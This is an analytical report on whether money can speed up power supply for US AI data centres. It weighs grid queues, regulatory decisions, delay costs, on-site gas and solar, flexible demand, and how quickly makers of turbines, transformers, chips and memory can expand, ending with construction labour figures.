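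A data centre could make the same bargain, accepting interruptions to its grid supply in return for an earlier connection. It would switch to batteries or backup generators when the grid is short of capacity. Grid operators can offer this without letting anyone jump the queue.

### The federal decisions of 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. Its 2026 decisions are mostly meant to speed up studies and create new kinds of service for users who limit how much power they take from the grid. None of them lets a developer pay to go first.

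On 18 June, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large users or change them. It asked for faster studies, services for flexible users, and a way to study a data centre together with a nearby power plant. FERC left the siting of power plants and the setting of retail rates to the states.

PJM replied on 16 November with a plan to study large users and new power plants together in a single 12-month process. PJM expects the new process to be twice as fast as the current one, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first application window would open in late November 2027, so the first studies would finish around the end of 2028. Any new lines would come later. Even if FERC approves the plan, it will have almost no effect on the data centres due in 2027 and 2028.

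In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan that would have required new large users to bring their own power or risk losing supply first in an emergency. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains that FERC wanted state officials to decide who loses power first.

PJM's extra purchase of capacity shows how little supply a high price can add in the short run. PJM offered contracts of up to 15 years and capped the average price at $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, a gigawatt would cost about $200 million a year, which the owner of a gigawatt data centre could easily afford. But the winning plants would have to begin operating only by the year starting in mid-2032, and FERC suspended the purchase until February 2027 while it considers who should pay.

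### Why developers can afford expensive power

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that trouble getting power will add months, but not years, to construction times. Its main reason is that the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as the power.

The arithmetic for a gigawatt used continuously for a year, at $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), is:

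**1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 = $526 million**

Epoch AI's $38 billion estimate for a site with 1 GW of IT power includes $26 billion of computing equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that computing equipment lasts four years and that buildings, power equipment and cooling last 15. On those assumptions, the yearly depreciation is:

**$26 billion ÷ 4 + $12 billion ÷ 15 = $7.3 billion**

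Together, these costs come to about $7.8 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would add another $0.5 billion, or about 7%. A finished site without power would lose $20 million a day in depreciation, so a 26-day wait would cost as much as the extra spending on electricity for a year. Including the power used for cooling would raise the electricity bill by perhaps a fifth, which makes little difference to the comparison.

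As with the missing transformers, an owner would lose less by waiting to buy the chips until power is certain. Owners can often wait, because the chips usually arrive near the end of construction.

### What a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow for this in a financial model of a 100 MW data centre, which they value at roughly $10 billion over its life. In their model, a delay costs money mostly by postponing revenue.

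| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price up 50% | $221 million |
| Electricity price doubled | $441 million |
| On-site turbine price doubled | $168 million |
| Price of gas for on-site power doubled | $20 million |

They conclude that time to power, the wait to get electricity to the computers, matters more than the price of electricity. This supports Epoch AI's argument, but by a much narrower margin than idle chips would suggest. A one-year delay costs only about a quarter more than permanently doubling the electricity price. Even this margin is uncertain, because the losses rise unevenly. The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six only $190 million, and the six after that $334 million. This pattern has no obvious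 commercial explanation, so it is probably a quirk of the model.

Paying more for power is easier to justify if the high price is temporary, and most developers see on-site power as a stopgap until their grid connection is ready. The model assumes electricity at $75 per MWh, so a constant 100 MW supply costs about $66 million a year. Paying double for three years would cost a little under $200 million extra before tax, much less than the $543 million lost through a one-year delay.

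All of this depends on customers paying well for the computing. The model assumes that each Nvidia GB200 unit rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time, which brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At lower rental prices, a delay would cost less and cheap electricity would matter more.

### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Gas is the most common choice for on-site power. The cheapest large gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a turbine to generate more electricity. According to Epoch AI, these take 36 to 48 months from order to operation. Smaller turbines based on jet engines take 18 to 24 months but can cost over 50% more. Some developers instead use reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a car engine burns petrol.

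A combined-cycle plant costs about $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.5 billion for a gigawatt, according to Works in Progress. A faster plant that cost 50% more would still add only about a tenth to the price of a $38 billion data centre. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of the turbines does less harm than a three-month delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power takes one to two years to obtain and can get a site running a year or more sooner than waiting for the grid.

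The market-research firm TrendForce counts about 56 GW of on-site generation planned for American data centres in 2024 and 2025, including more than 20 GW in Texas. But announced power plants deserve the same suspicion as announced data centres. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* describes only a few of the planned campuses with over 5 GW of on-site power as credible.

Orders are better evidence than plans. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI Power Crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview, lists at least 12 manufacturers with orders of more than 400 MW for on-site gas power at American data centres. If that means 400 MW each, they had more than 4.8 GW on order by January 2026. One of them, the Korean company Doosan, was supplying about 2 GW of turbines to xAI. The true total is probably well above that 4.8 GW, but it is still far below the 56 GW of plans.

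Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They cost more per unit than turbines, so buyers pay for speed or for lower pollution. According to MishTalk's *AI Data Centers Build Their Own Power Plants*, the manufacturer Bloom Energy supplies companies that need on-site power, often in a hurry. Fuel cells do not remove the need for a gas pipeline, which held up Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

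### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels need no pipeline, and an off-grid site does not have to wait for a connection. Epoch AI cites a proposal for off-grid data centres of 100 MW to 1 GW that would run on solar power and batteries, with some gas for backup. According to the proposal, a large site could take around two years, but its estimates of one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for building add up to two to four years. At the slow end, this is no faster than a typical grid connection.

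The sites would also need a lot of land. To allow for nights and cloudy weather, Epoch AI assumes that solar panels can meet data-centre demand equal to a fifth of their capacity. On that basis, a 1 GW data centre would need 5 GW of panels, covering about 150 square kilometres, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The United States was installing about 40 GW of solar a year in 2024, enough for about 8 GW of data centres if they took all of it.

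In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre powered mainly by solar. Developers who can pay almost any price for electricity have so far preferred gas, which suggests that solar's land use and reliability deter them more than its cost.

### Cutting use at peak hours

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as during a heatwave, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. A study cited by both Epoch AI and Works in Progress estimates that the American grid could supply another 76 GW of data centres if those data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. This is most of the 100 GW that Epoch AI assumes AI will need by 2030.

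The study spreads a 0.25% cut over about 85 hours a year, reducing the data centre's power by roughly a quarter on average during those hours. Works in Progress describes this as disconnecting for 22 hours a year, which would be about the same total reduction. Losing 0.25% of a year's computing would waste about $18 million of the $7.3 billion in depreciation on a gigawatt site. To avoid losing any, the owner could cover the whole gigawatt with four-hour batteries for $1.3 billion, at $1,300 per kilowatt.

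Agreeing to reduce power use when the grid operator asks is far cheaper than building a power plant, yet surprisingly few data centres do it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) remarks that if it were easy, data centres would already be doing it. The grid operator has to trust the data centre to reduce its power when asked, and the owner has to be able to interrupt its computers without ruining the work. Until recently, many grids also had no suitable service to offer. When PJM proposed a scheme that could become compulsory if too few users volunteered, data centres objected that they would get worse service than existing customers.

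The 76 GW is also a total for most of the country, so the lines to a particular site may still lack room. Larger cuts bring diminishing returns too, as a 1% cut, four times as large, would free 126 GW, only about two thirds more. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports on advice to the US energy secretary that flexible use can ease the strain on the grid but can't replace power that is always available.

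Existing schemes are small. Google has agreed to reduce its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. In June 2026 it also agreed to finance payments to households and businesses that cut theirs, which would free 100 MW, according to Semafor's *Data center energy challenges are mounting*. It would take 760 schemes of that size to free 76 GW. Flexible use probably offers the most benefit for its cost of any of these alternatives, but the 76 GW estimate is still almost untested at scale.

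### How xAI powered Colossus

Colossus, xAI's data centre near Memphis, is the best-known case of a developer refusing to wait for the grid. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, later than its main rivals, and it was hurrying to catch up. The company brought 140 MW of computing online in 122 days. When the site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, about 6% of what it needed.

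xAI made up the difference with gas turbines. It rented some of them, and started using turbines before it had permits. Works in Progress puts the eventual total at 422 MW, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues at roughly 460 MW. The plan was to move to grid power once the utility had upgraded its lines and to keep the generators for emergencies. For later expansion, the company even bought a gas plant overseas and took it apart to ship it to the United States.

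The turbines reportedly had no pollution controls. They emit nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory diseases. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME* that found nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in neighbourhoods near Colossus after xAI installed the turbines.

xAI therefore bought its speed partly with money and partly at the expense of its neighbours' air. A developer that waited for permits and fitted pollution controls would have taken longer, so 122 days is a poor guide to what money alone can achieve. It does show that the grid need not set the pace for a site of 140 MW.

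### The limits of on-site power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that on-site power works well for sites of a few hundred megawatts but becomes difficult at several gigawatts. A site without a grid connection has to buy extra turbines, and often batteries, as backup. Few contractors have built on-site power at that scale, and the rules are uncertain. TrendForce finds that most large campuses still depend on the grid for backup and a stable supply, so on-site power only postpones their grid connection.

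On-site power may still save a typical American data centre project up to a year and a half. Carnegie estimates that a large American data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to first operation, compared with 42 in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues believe the American figure would be closer to the German one without on-site power. The size of the saving is a matter of judgement, since the two countries differ in many other ways.

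Epoch AI's claim that power will delay construction by months rather than years is convincing for a single developer with a site of a few hundred megawatts, but less certain for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI suggests that data centres could buy turbines that other customers have ordered, but that would not increase the total supply. Developers who stop waiting for a grid connection often have to wait for equipment instead, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028.

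## How quickly do makers of turbines, transformers and chips expand?

The queue for large gas turbines now reaches into the 2030s. GE Vernova, which took over General Electric's energy businesses in 2024, provides the clearest view of it because the company publishes its order numbers every quarter and its managers explain to investors why they are or aren't expanding.

### GE Vernova's order book

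A customer usually begins with a slot reservation, a deposit that holds a place on the production line. The company turns the reservation into a firm order only when the project has a credible schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. Firm orders that haven't shipped make up the backlog.

In July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) had 116 GW of gas equipment under contract, of which 53 GW was backlog and 63 GW was reservations. Press reports often merge the two. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) calls the whole amount a backlog, although more than half of it is reservations that may never become orders.

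The total rose from 83 GW at the start of the year to 122 GW by the end of September. GE Vernova (2026) expected at least 130 GW by the end of December, which now looks low. On 3 December, chief executive Scott Strazik expected to sign 15 to 20 GW in the fourth quarter, according to the financial news site MarketBeat. Less about 5 GW of shipments, that would bring the total to 132 to 137 GW at the end of the year.

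In July, the company expected that by the end of the year it would have sold most of its production slots through 2030 and more than half of those for 2031. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it then sold several slots for 2032 during the third quarter. Strazik said that after delivery, a large turbine could need another 18 months on site before it runs, compared with perhaps six for an aeroderivative, a smaller turbine based on a jet engine. A large turbine shipped in 2031 might therefore produce its first electricity in 2032 or 2033. Some customers buy both kinds and run the small ones until the large ones are ready.

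Data centres account for only about 20% of the turbine capacity under contract. The rest is for utilities and other traditional customers, and the buyers are in about 25 countries. An American data-centre developer can therefore get more turbines by outbidding a foreign utility, even if factories don't increase production.

### Current output and planned expansion

Strazik put the company's earlier output at about 3 GW a quarter, or 12 GW a year, while the chief financial officer spoke of going from 15 to 20 GW a year. Shipments suggest both were roughly right. The company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026. It must have shipped about 4 GW in the first quarter, because it signed 21 GW while its total awaiting delivery rose by only 17 GW, from 83 to 100 GW (GE Vernova, 2026).

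Shipments then jumped to 5 GW in the third quarter, as planned. The company intends to keep to that pace, which equals 20 GW a year. It should ship about 17 GW in the whole of 2026.

The plans beyond 20 GW have grown with the order book:

| Date | Gas equipment under contract | Planned output |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Nearly 70 GW expected by December | 20 GW a year, with no case for more |
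| December 2025 | About 80 GW expected by the end of the month | 24 GW in 2028 |
| July 2026 | 116 GW | 30 GW in 2030 |
| December 2026 | At least 130 GW | 30 GW in 2030, "not capping" it there |

The trade publication Utility Dive reported the October position, and MarketBeat reported the latest one. In under a year, GE Vernova went from seeing no reason to exceed 20 GW to planning 50% more. Its managers had seemed firmly opposed to expansion but changed their minds when enough customers signed up.

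The company is expanding cheaply, within its existing factories. Of the extra 4 GW a year due by 2028, half will come from a plant in Belfort, France, which will make more of an older, less efficient 90 MW turbine without new investment. The other half will come from Greenville, South Carolina, where the company is installing most of about 400 new machines and a new labour contract allows normal shifts at weekends. The company hired workers a year before it needed them so that they could train beside experienced staff.

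Although most of those machines will be in place by the end of 2026, output won't reach 24 GW until 2028. GE Vernova (2025) said the machines need parts from suppliers who also have to expand. The scarce parts are castings and forgings, the metal pieces that become blades, discs and shafts. By July 2026 the company expected the supplies for the 2028 increase to arrive in 2027. The shortage has moved one step up the supply chain, to foundries and forges whose managers must also decide whether to expand.

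GE Vernova could finance a faster expansion if it wanted one. In the first half of 2026, the whole company generated about $10 billion in free cash flow, much of it from customers' deposits. It spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment combined, and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In October, its board doubled the limit on share buybacks to $20 billion. Because more cash would make little difference, a still higher price would have to change the company's view of what extra capacity would earn in order to speed up expansion.

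### How much have turbine prices risen?

In October 2026, Strazik said that the price per kilowatt of that year's gas orders would be about 50% higher than in 2025. In December, he said that new contracts were 10% to 20% more expensive than at the end of 2025, on a comparable basis. Both figures can be right because they have different starting dates and cover different mixes of equipment.

The 50% figure compares the averages for two whole years. Prices rose throughout 2025 and fastest in the fourth quarter, so the 2025 average is well below the year-end price. The mix of equipment also changed. Customers bought more aeroderivatives, which cost more per kilowatt, and more of the additional equipment for combined-cycle plants. The 10% to 20% figure leaves out both effects.

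Taking 15% as the comparable rise since the end of 2025:

**1.50 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.30**

The remaining 30% must come from price rises during 2025 and the change in mix, but GE Vernova doesn't publish the split. The order figures also lag prices, because a reservation that becomes an order in 2026 carries a price agreed earlier. A buyer negotiating for a turbine in December 2026 faces a price 10% to 20% higher than a year before, which is a steep rise but much smaller than the headline one.

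The turbine is also only part of a power plant, so a 50% rise in turbine prices would raise the cost of the whole plant by much less than 50%. Utility Dive reported that Strazik accepted an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt as an illustration of the American market in October 2025. That estimate almost certainly includes construction and other equipment, because Works in Progress gives the same figure for a complete combined-cycle plant.

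### A rough elasticity for turbines

The company had announced its expansion to 20 GW a year, and had hired people and installed machines for it, before customers placed their 2026 orders. The 2026 increase in price therefore did not cause the 2026 increase in output, and dividing one by the other does not measure how quickly output responds to price. Going from 12 or 15 GW a year to 20 GW is a rise of 33% to 67%, so dividing by the 50% price increase would give an elasticity of 0.7 to 1.3 within a single year, which would wrongly suggest a very fast response.

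Its first substantial price increase came in May 2024, but customers did not start paying it until that November. Output jumped in the third quarter of 2026, more than two years after the first increase.

A better calculation starts after the expansion to 20 GW a year, which was already under way. The company plans to stay at that rate through 2027 and reach 30 GW a year in 2030.

| | After one year (2027) | After four years (2030) |
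|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 20 GW | 30 GW |
| Change from late 2026 | 0% | 50% |
| Elasticity if the price rise is 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity if the price rise is 15% | 0 | 3.3 |

The four-year elasticity is probably closer to 1 than to 3.3, because the 15% counts only the price rise since the end of 2025, and the company was surely also responding to earlier increases. If turbine prices doubled between early 2024 and late 2026, and output goes from 12 or 15 GW to 30 GW by 2030, the elasticity over about six years would be similar, at 1 to 1.5. The doubling is an assumption, but a plausible one given the increases the company has described.

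These numbers are rough. The output for 2030 is a plan, and nobody knows what a turbine will cost by then. The 50% price rise includes the change in mix as well as actual price increases. The price figures also leave out the longer wait, which has gone from a few years to five or more. The company seems to respond at least as much to how many years of orders it holds as to the price of each order. At the July meeting, a Goldman Sachs analyst recalled the company's earlier guidance that it might add more capacity if contracts exceeded about five years of output. Contracts stood at 116 GW, which is 5.8 years of output at 20 GW a year.

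Some of the new capacity may also go to maintenance. Large turbines that run continuously need a major overhaul about every four years, and an overhaul uses many of the same parts as a new turbine. In the short run, though, the company may favour new turbines over maintenance. Strazik told the December conference that new equipment could sometimes take priority over upgrades to existing turbines. The electricity lost by delaying those upgrades would offset part of the gain from the new equipment.

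Even so, the contrast between one year and four is too large for these problems to explain. Someone buying a turbine in 2026 could do almost nothing to change how many are made in 2027, but their order may well help raise the number made in 2030.

### The gas boom around 2000

When US developers suddenly wanted more gas plants, the capacity they completed each year grew roughly sixfold in three years, from around 10 GW in 1999 to nearly 60 GW in 2002, according to data from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The 2002 US figure is about twice the gas turbine capacity that GE Vernova plans to produce worldwide in 2030, although this comparison slightly overstates the earlier boom because plant capacity includes steam turbines.

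Many of the buyers were independent power companies that sold electricity in newly deregulated markets. They reserved turbines in bulk, often before they had a site, and banks lent freely against the expected profits. Manufacturers expanded, and much of the world's turbine output went to American projects.

Then the companies buying turbines ran out of money. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, and lenders withdrew. Wholesale electricity prices fell in much of the country because so many new plants had opened, while gas became more expensive. NRG Energy and Mirant, two of the largest independent power companies, filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. Developers cancelled turbine orders or left finished plants idle for much of the year.

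The industry later made a similar mistake worldwide. In 2017, Siemens estimated that manufacturers could build about 400 large gas turbines a year, but customers wanted only about 110. Siemens and General Electric both cut thousands of jobs in their power businesses. Managers who lived through that would need unusually good evidence of demand before building another factory.

The boom is strong evidence that the supply of turbines and power plants doesn't inherently take a decade to expand. But it's an optimistic guide to the late 2020s, because demand is now strong in many countries at once, and American developers can't draw on the rest of the world's output as easily as they did then. American grid queues are also much longer now.

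### Other turbine makers

GE Vernova's main rivals have long queues too. Jaffe (2026) reports that Siemens Energy booked 15 GW in a single quarter, which took its backlog to 69 GW, and that Mitsubishi had 35 GW of orders for its largest turbines. Adding GE Vernova's 116 GW brings the total to 220 GW, though the companies may not all treat reservations the same way.

GE Vernova's two rivals, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Siemens Energy, are expanding. Mitsubishi first planned to raise its turbine capacity by 30%, then said in 2025 that it would double capacity over two years. In February 2026, Siemens Energy announced a $1 billion investment in American factories, including a return to making large gas turbines in North Carolina. If these plans succeed, the industry's elasticity could be higher than GE Vernova's alone.

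High prices have also attracted newcomers. Doosan, the Korean company that supplies xAI, is now competing for American orders of large turbines. Boom Supersonic, a start-up founded to build a passenger jet, has adapted its engine design into a 42 MW power turbine. Its first customer, Crusoe, the builder of the Abilene campus, ordered 29 of them, a total of 1.2 GW. An order this large from a company with no turbines in service suggests that developers badly want more of them, but it will add supply only if Boom can manufacture a product it has never sold before.

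GE Vernova has shown little concern about competition from smaller generators. At the December 2025 meeting, an analyst pointed out that one of their largest makers had just announced plans to more than double its capacity. Strazik replied that he couldn't think of a sale his company had lost to them, and that they helped by supplying power until a large turbine arrived. By July 2026 he was slightly less sure. He expected supply and demand for large turbines to stay balanced for five or six years, but found it harder to predict how much small equipment would reach the market. That uncertainty gives GE Vernova a reason to be careful, but small generators are also data-centre developers' best hope of getting power before 2030, although they burn more fuel.

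### Transformers

Transformer production should be easier to expand than turbine production, because transformers have no blades that must withstand burning gas and many more companies know how to make them. But large transformers are custom-built, workers wind much of the copper by hand, and the core needs a special electrical steel that only one company makes in the United States.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for a power transformer, and 144 weeks for the very large units that connect power plants to the grid. Both waits are well below the four or five years that New York University's Development Research Institute gives for 2026. Waits may have grown since 2025, and the longer figure probably also describes the worst cases. Wood Mackenzie put the price of a power transformer at 77% above its 2019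 level.

More recent price increases look milder. GE Vernova, which also makes transformers and switchgear, expects order prices across its electrical equipment business to rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026. Revenue in that business grew much faster, rising 29% in the second quarter, excluding an acquisition. Revenue reflects prices agreed in earlier years, so the gap between the two figures doesn't accurately measure growth in volume, but much of the revenue growth almost certainly came from higher volume.

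Unit counts support this. The company shipped about 9,000 units of one type of switchgear in 2025 and planned about 10,500 for 2026. It planned to achieve this 17% increase by adding shifts and automation in existing factories.

New factories take longer. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant for large transformers in Virginia, which it expects to open in 2028. Siemens Energy planned to begin making them in North Carolina in early 2027. GE Vernova instead paid $5.3 billion for the half of the transformer maker Prolec GE that it didn't own. The purchase itself didn't add any production, but it allowed GE Vernova to fill American orders from its factories abroad, and the company took $800 million of such orders in the first half of 2026. It expects investment in Prolec's own factories to raise their output substantially in 2028.

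Imports have responded sooner. Wood Mackenzie estimated that they would provide about 80% of US power transformers in 2025. According to its data, the United States imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of that year, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. American buyers found this extra supply within three years, despite tariffs and official worries about Chinese equipment in the grid. But China's factories already existed, so the figures mostly show how fast trade can change direction. Imports give American manufacturers another reason to hesitate before expanding, since a change in tariffs could determine whether a new factory is profitable.

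At the December 2025 meeting, a Bank of America analyst asked Strazik about this risk, noting that Chinese, Korean and Brazilian companies were adding capacity in North America. Strazik agreed that supply was much harder to predict for grid equipment than for gas turbines, and said the company therefore had to be "especially thoughtful" about expanding. When a market is easy to enter, the industry can expand faster, but each company has more reason to fear that its rivals will expand too.

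GE Vernova signs framework agreements with large utilities. These show how much each customer expects to need, though they aren't firm orders. Strazik said demand in the agreements still exceeded the capacity the company was building, which suggests that GE Vernova expects to sell everything its new lines can produce.

### Chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, which Nvidia and others design. Chip factories, or fabs, are slow to build because nearly everything in them has to be exact. Builders first put up a structure that barely vibrates and a clean room with almost no dust. Engineers then install hundreds of machines, some of which have waiting lists, and adjust the process until most of the chips on each wafer work. Even in a finished fab, an advanced wafer takes around three months to process.

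TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years is longer, probably because it includes more of the planning and the slow increase in output after opening. TSMC planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. Wei told investors that this spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

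He also said he was "very nervous" about the investment and that getting it wrong would be a disaster for TSMC. Before approving it, he spoke to the companies that buy chips and to the cloud companies that buy from them, and asked for evidence that AI was earning money.

TSMC's earlier caution partly explains the supply of chips in 2026. Its capital spending fell from $36.3 billion in 2022 to $29.8 billion in 2024, even though demand for AI chips took off in between. The cut was reasonable because phone and computer sales were weak. But spending takes two to three years to add capacity, so the cut left TSMC with less new capacity just as AI companies wanted more chips than it could make.

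TSMC rations advanced chips mostly by allocating capacity among customers, not by raising prices. Press reports put its price increases for these chips in 2026 at 3% to 10%, which is very small for a product in such short supply. Much of the profit from scarcity goes to Nvidia instead. It is therefore nearly impossible to calculate a meaningful elasticity from TSMC's prices.

Output is nevertheless growing fast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year:

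**2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5**

No fab programme could expand that quickly. Much of the growth comes from better designs, which get more computing out of each wafer, and from wafers that would once have become phone or computer chips. Designs can keep improving for a long time, but TSMC has a limited number of those wafers to switch to AI. Epoch AI has separately estimated that leading AI chips perform about 40% more computing per watt each year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing by 1.4 gives growth of about 1.8 times a year in the electricity the new chips need.

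### Memory

AI chips need fast memory beside them. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. This memory consists of stacked layers and needs about three times as much wafer area per unit of storage as ordinary memory. Switching a production line to AI memory therefore reduces the supply of ordinary memory by much more than it increases the supply of AI memory.

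In February 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the main working memory of computers, would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter, after a sharp rise at the end of 2025. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more memory in 2026. Attributing all of this growth to the first-quarter price rise gives a supply elasticity of about 0.2. The true short-run figure must be lower, because prices had also risen earlier and companies would have shipped more memory anyway. Higher memory prices made phones and personal computers more expensive.

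Memory makers have good reason to be cautious about expanding during a boom. In 2022 and 2023, after a rush of pandemic orders, customers had more memory than they needed and prices collapsed. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, and SK Hynix cut its investment for 2023 by more than half. Those cuts helped cause the shortage that followed.

In December 2025, Micron said it could supply only half to two thirds of what several important customers wanted. It brought forward the first wafers from its first new Idaho fab, but only to mid-2027, and expected supply from its planned New York site around 2030. Even with prices doubled, Micron couldn't have finished a clean room any sooner.

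### Do chips limit expansion more than power?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that power is a difficult problem with many solutions. Developers can generate it in several ways and can afford to overpay for any of them. Advanced chips have fewer alternatives, since they depend on one foundry, three memory makers and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer. Dylan Patel expected ASML to make about 70 of these machines in 2026 and little more than 100 a year by the end of the decade.

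On those numbers, ASML would raise its yearly output by a little over 40% in four years, while GE Vernova plans a 50% increase. Makers of lithography machines therefore don't seem much slower to expand than makers of turbines. Patel's argument depends more on the lack of substitutes, and that part is persuasive. A developer who can't get a large turbine can connect a hundred engines instead, but nobody can make Nvidia's latest chip on older lithography machines at a similar cost.

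Chip prices affect whether a data centre is worth building much more than transformer prices do. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of a site's budget, so tripling its price would more than double the cost of the whole data centre and make many projects uneconomic. Paying more to get round a shortage therefore works only when the scarce part is a small share of the budget.

The best counterevidence comes from companies that had chips they couldn't use. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was a lack of powered buildings close to where he needed them, and that chips could end up sitting in inventory. Power, not chips, clearly limited Microsoft at that point. This doesn't refute Patel, whose argument is mainly about the later years of the decade, when power projects begun in 2025 and 2026 will have had time to open.

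The constraint could well alternate between power and chips. If power is short for two years, developers will build a lot of power capacity, and the next shortage will be of chips. Patel's firm sells semiconductor research, which may bias him towards seeing the bottleneck there, but his view also fits how the two industries are structured. His view would be wrong if developers still had warehouses of unpowered chips in 2028.

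### Why long contracts can do more than high prices

Turbines, transformers, chips and memory have little in common as products, but their manufacturers face the same calculation. A new production line pays for itself only if demand outlasts the years of building it. Leaving out interest:

**years of strong demand needed = years to build + cost of expansion ÷ yearly profit from it**

Suppose an expansion costs $1 billion, takes three years to build, and then earns $400 million a year. To recover the cost, the manufacturer needs strong demand to last 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 years from the day work starts. If prices rise enough to double the profit, that falls to 3 + 1.25 = 4.25 years. No price can bring it below the three years of construction, so a manufacturer who expects the boom to end in two years won't expand.

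Now suppose a customer signs a contract to buy the whole output for five years after the line opens, at a price that earns only $250 million a year. The manufacturer is then sure of earning $1.25 billion and can go ahead, even though the profit is much lower than in either of the other cases. The contract raises supply more than the high price does because it covers the years the manufacturer is worried about.

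GE Vernova has been asking for contracts of this kind. In December 2025, Strazik said that his company usually raises prices and customers end up "getting grumpy when there's nothing left". He wanted the largest technology companies to commit instead to buying a minimum amount from 2031 to 2035. None had signed yet, but he expected at least two to do so in 2026. He also said that the company would have to invest further if the world kept buying about 80 GW of turbines a year until the mid-2030s, but that this discussion was at least 18 months away. Orders kept coming, and he announced the 30 GW target seven months later.

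Deposits give even more protection, because the manufacturer keeps at least part of the money if the customer drops out. GE Vernova says customers' down payments are funding its whole expansion to 30 GW. One of its contracts covers slightly less than 8 GW of equipment for a single SoftBank site in Ohio. According to MarketBeat, GE Vernova had collected more than half of the contract's value by December 2026, although most shipments aren't due until 2028 and 2029. Few industrial customers pay this much so early, and by doing so SoftBank has taken on much of the risk that would otherwise make GE Vernova cautious.

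Customers can also share the risk of a new product. One large cloud company is helping GE Vernova develop a solid-state transformer, which uses electronics to convert power and could replace several pieces of conventional equipment. The customer has promised to buy 1,000 of them from 2027 if the design meets specifications. Micron, which makes memory chips, has been negotiating multi-year contracts with firmer commitments than is usual in the industry.

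Manufacturers may also expand slowly to keep prices high. When a few companies dominate a market, each earns more if all of them hold back. At GE Vernova's December 2025 meeting, a Barclays analyst asked how it balanced the wish to keep its market share against its "position of responsibility" to keep "pricing in good shape". The question suggests that investors value restraint. Strazik answered by talking about market share and maintenance, and the company has since raised its target, which a firm determined to keep supply short would be unlikely to do. Still, caution and an interest in high prices would both lead the company to expand slowly, and nobody outside it can fully separate the two motives. If the restraint is deliberate, a long contract would help less, because it would reduce the manufacturer's risk but expanding would still mean giving up high prices.

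Contracts also depend on the customer staying solvent. The independent power companies of 2000 had reserved turbines years ahead, but those contracts were worth little once the companies were bankrupt. GE Vernova's customers in 2026 include some of the world's richest companies, but also developers who will need to borrow most of what they have promised to spend.

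## Can money buy enough workers and permission to build?

A contract can persuade a turbine maker to expand, but money does not increase the supply of electricians or zoning approvals as directly. Higher pay draws workers from other building sites long before it brings new workers into the trade, and a town may not want a data centre for any amount a developer has offered.

### The shortage of 439,000 workers

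Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a contractors' trade group, said in its January press release *ABC* (2025) that construction needed to attract 439,000 net new workers in 2025. This is the most widely repeated number for the labour shortage. It is a forecast from a model, not a count of empty jobs. ABC predicts how much construction spending will grow, then assumes about 3,550 jobs for each extra billion dollars, according to Contractor Supply Magazine's *ABC* (2025). The model also takes in job openings, unemployment and expected retirements, according to ENR's *Construction Needs Over 439,000 New Workers in 2025, Says ABC*.

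If the whole 439,000 came from extra spending, the growth would have to be:

**439,000 ÷ 3,550 ≈ $124 billion**

That is more than 5% of what the United States spends on construction in a year. The hiring never happened, as Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures show construction employment staying near 8.3 million throughout 2025. Hourly pay in the industry rose by roughly 4%, close to the average for all private employers. If contractors had been short of 439,000 people, they would surely have bid wages up faster.

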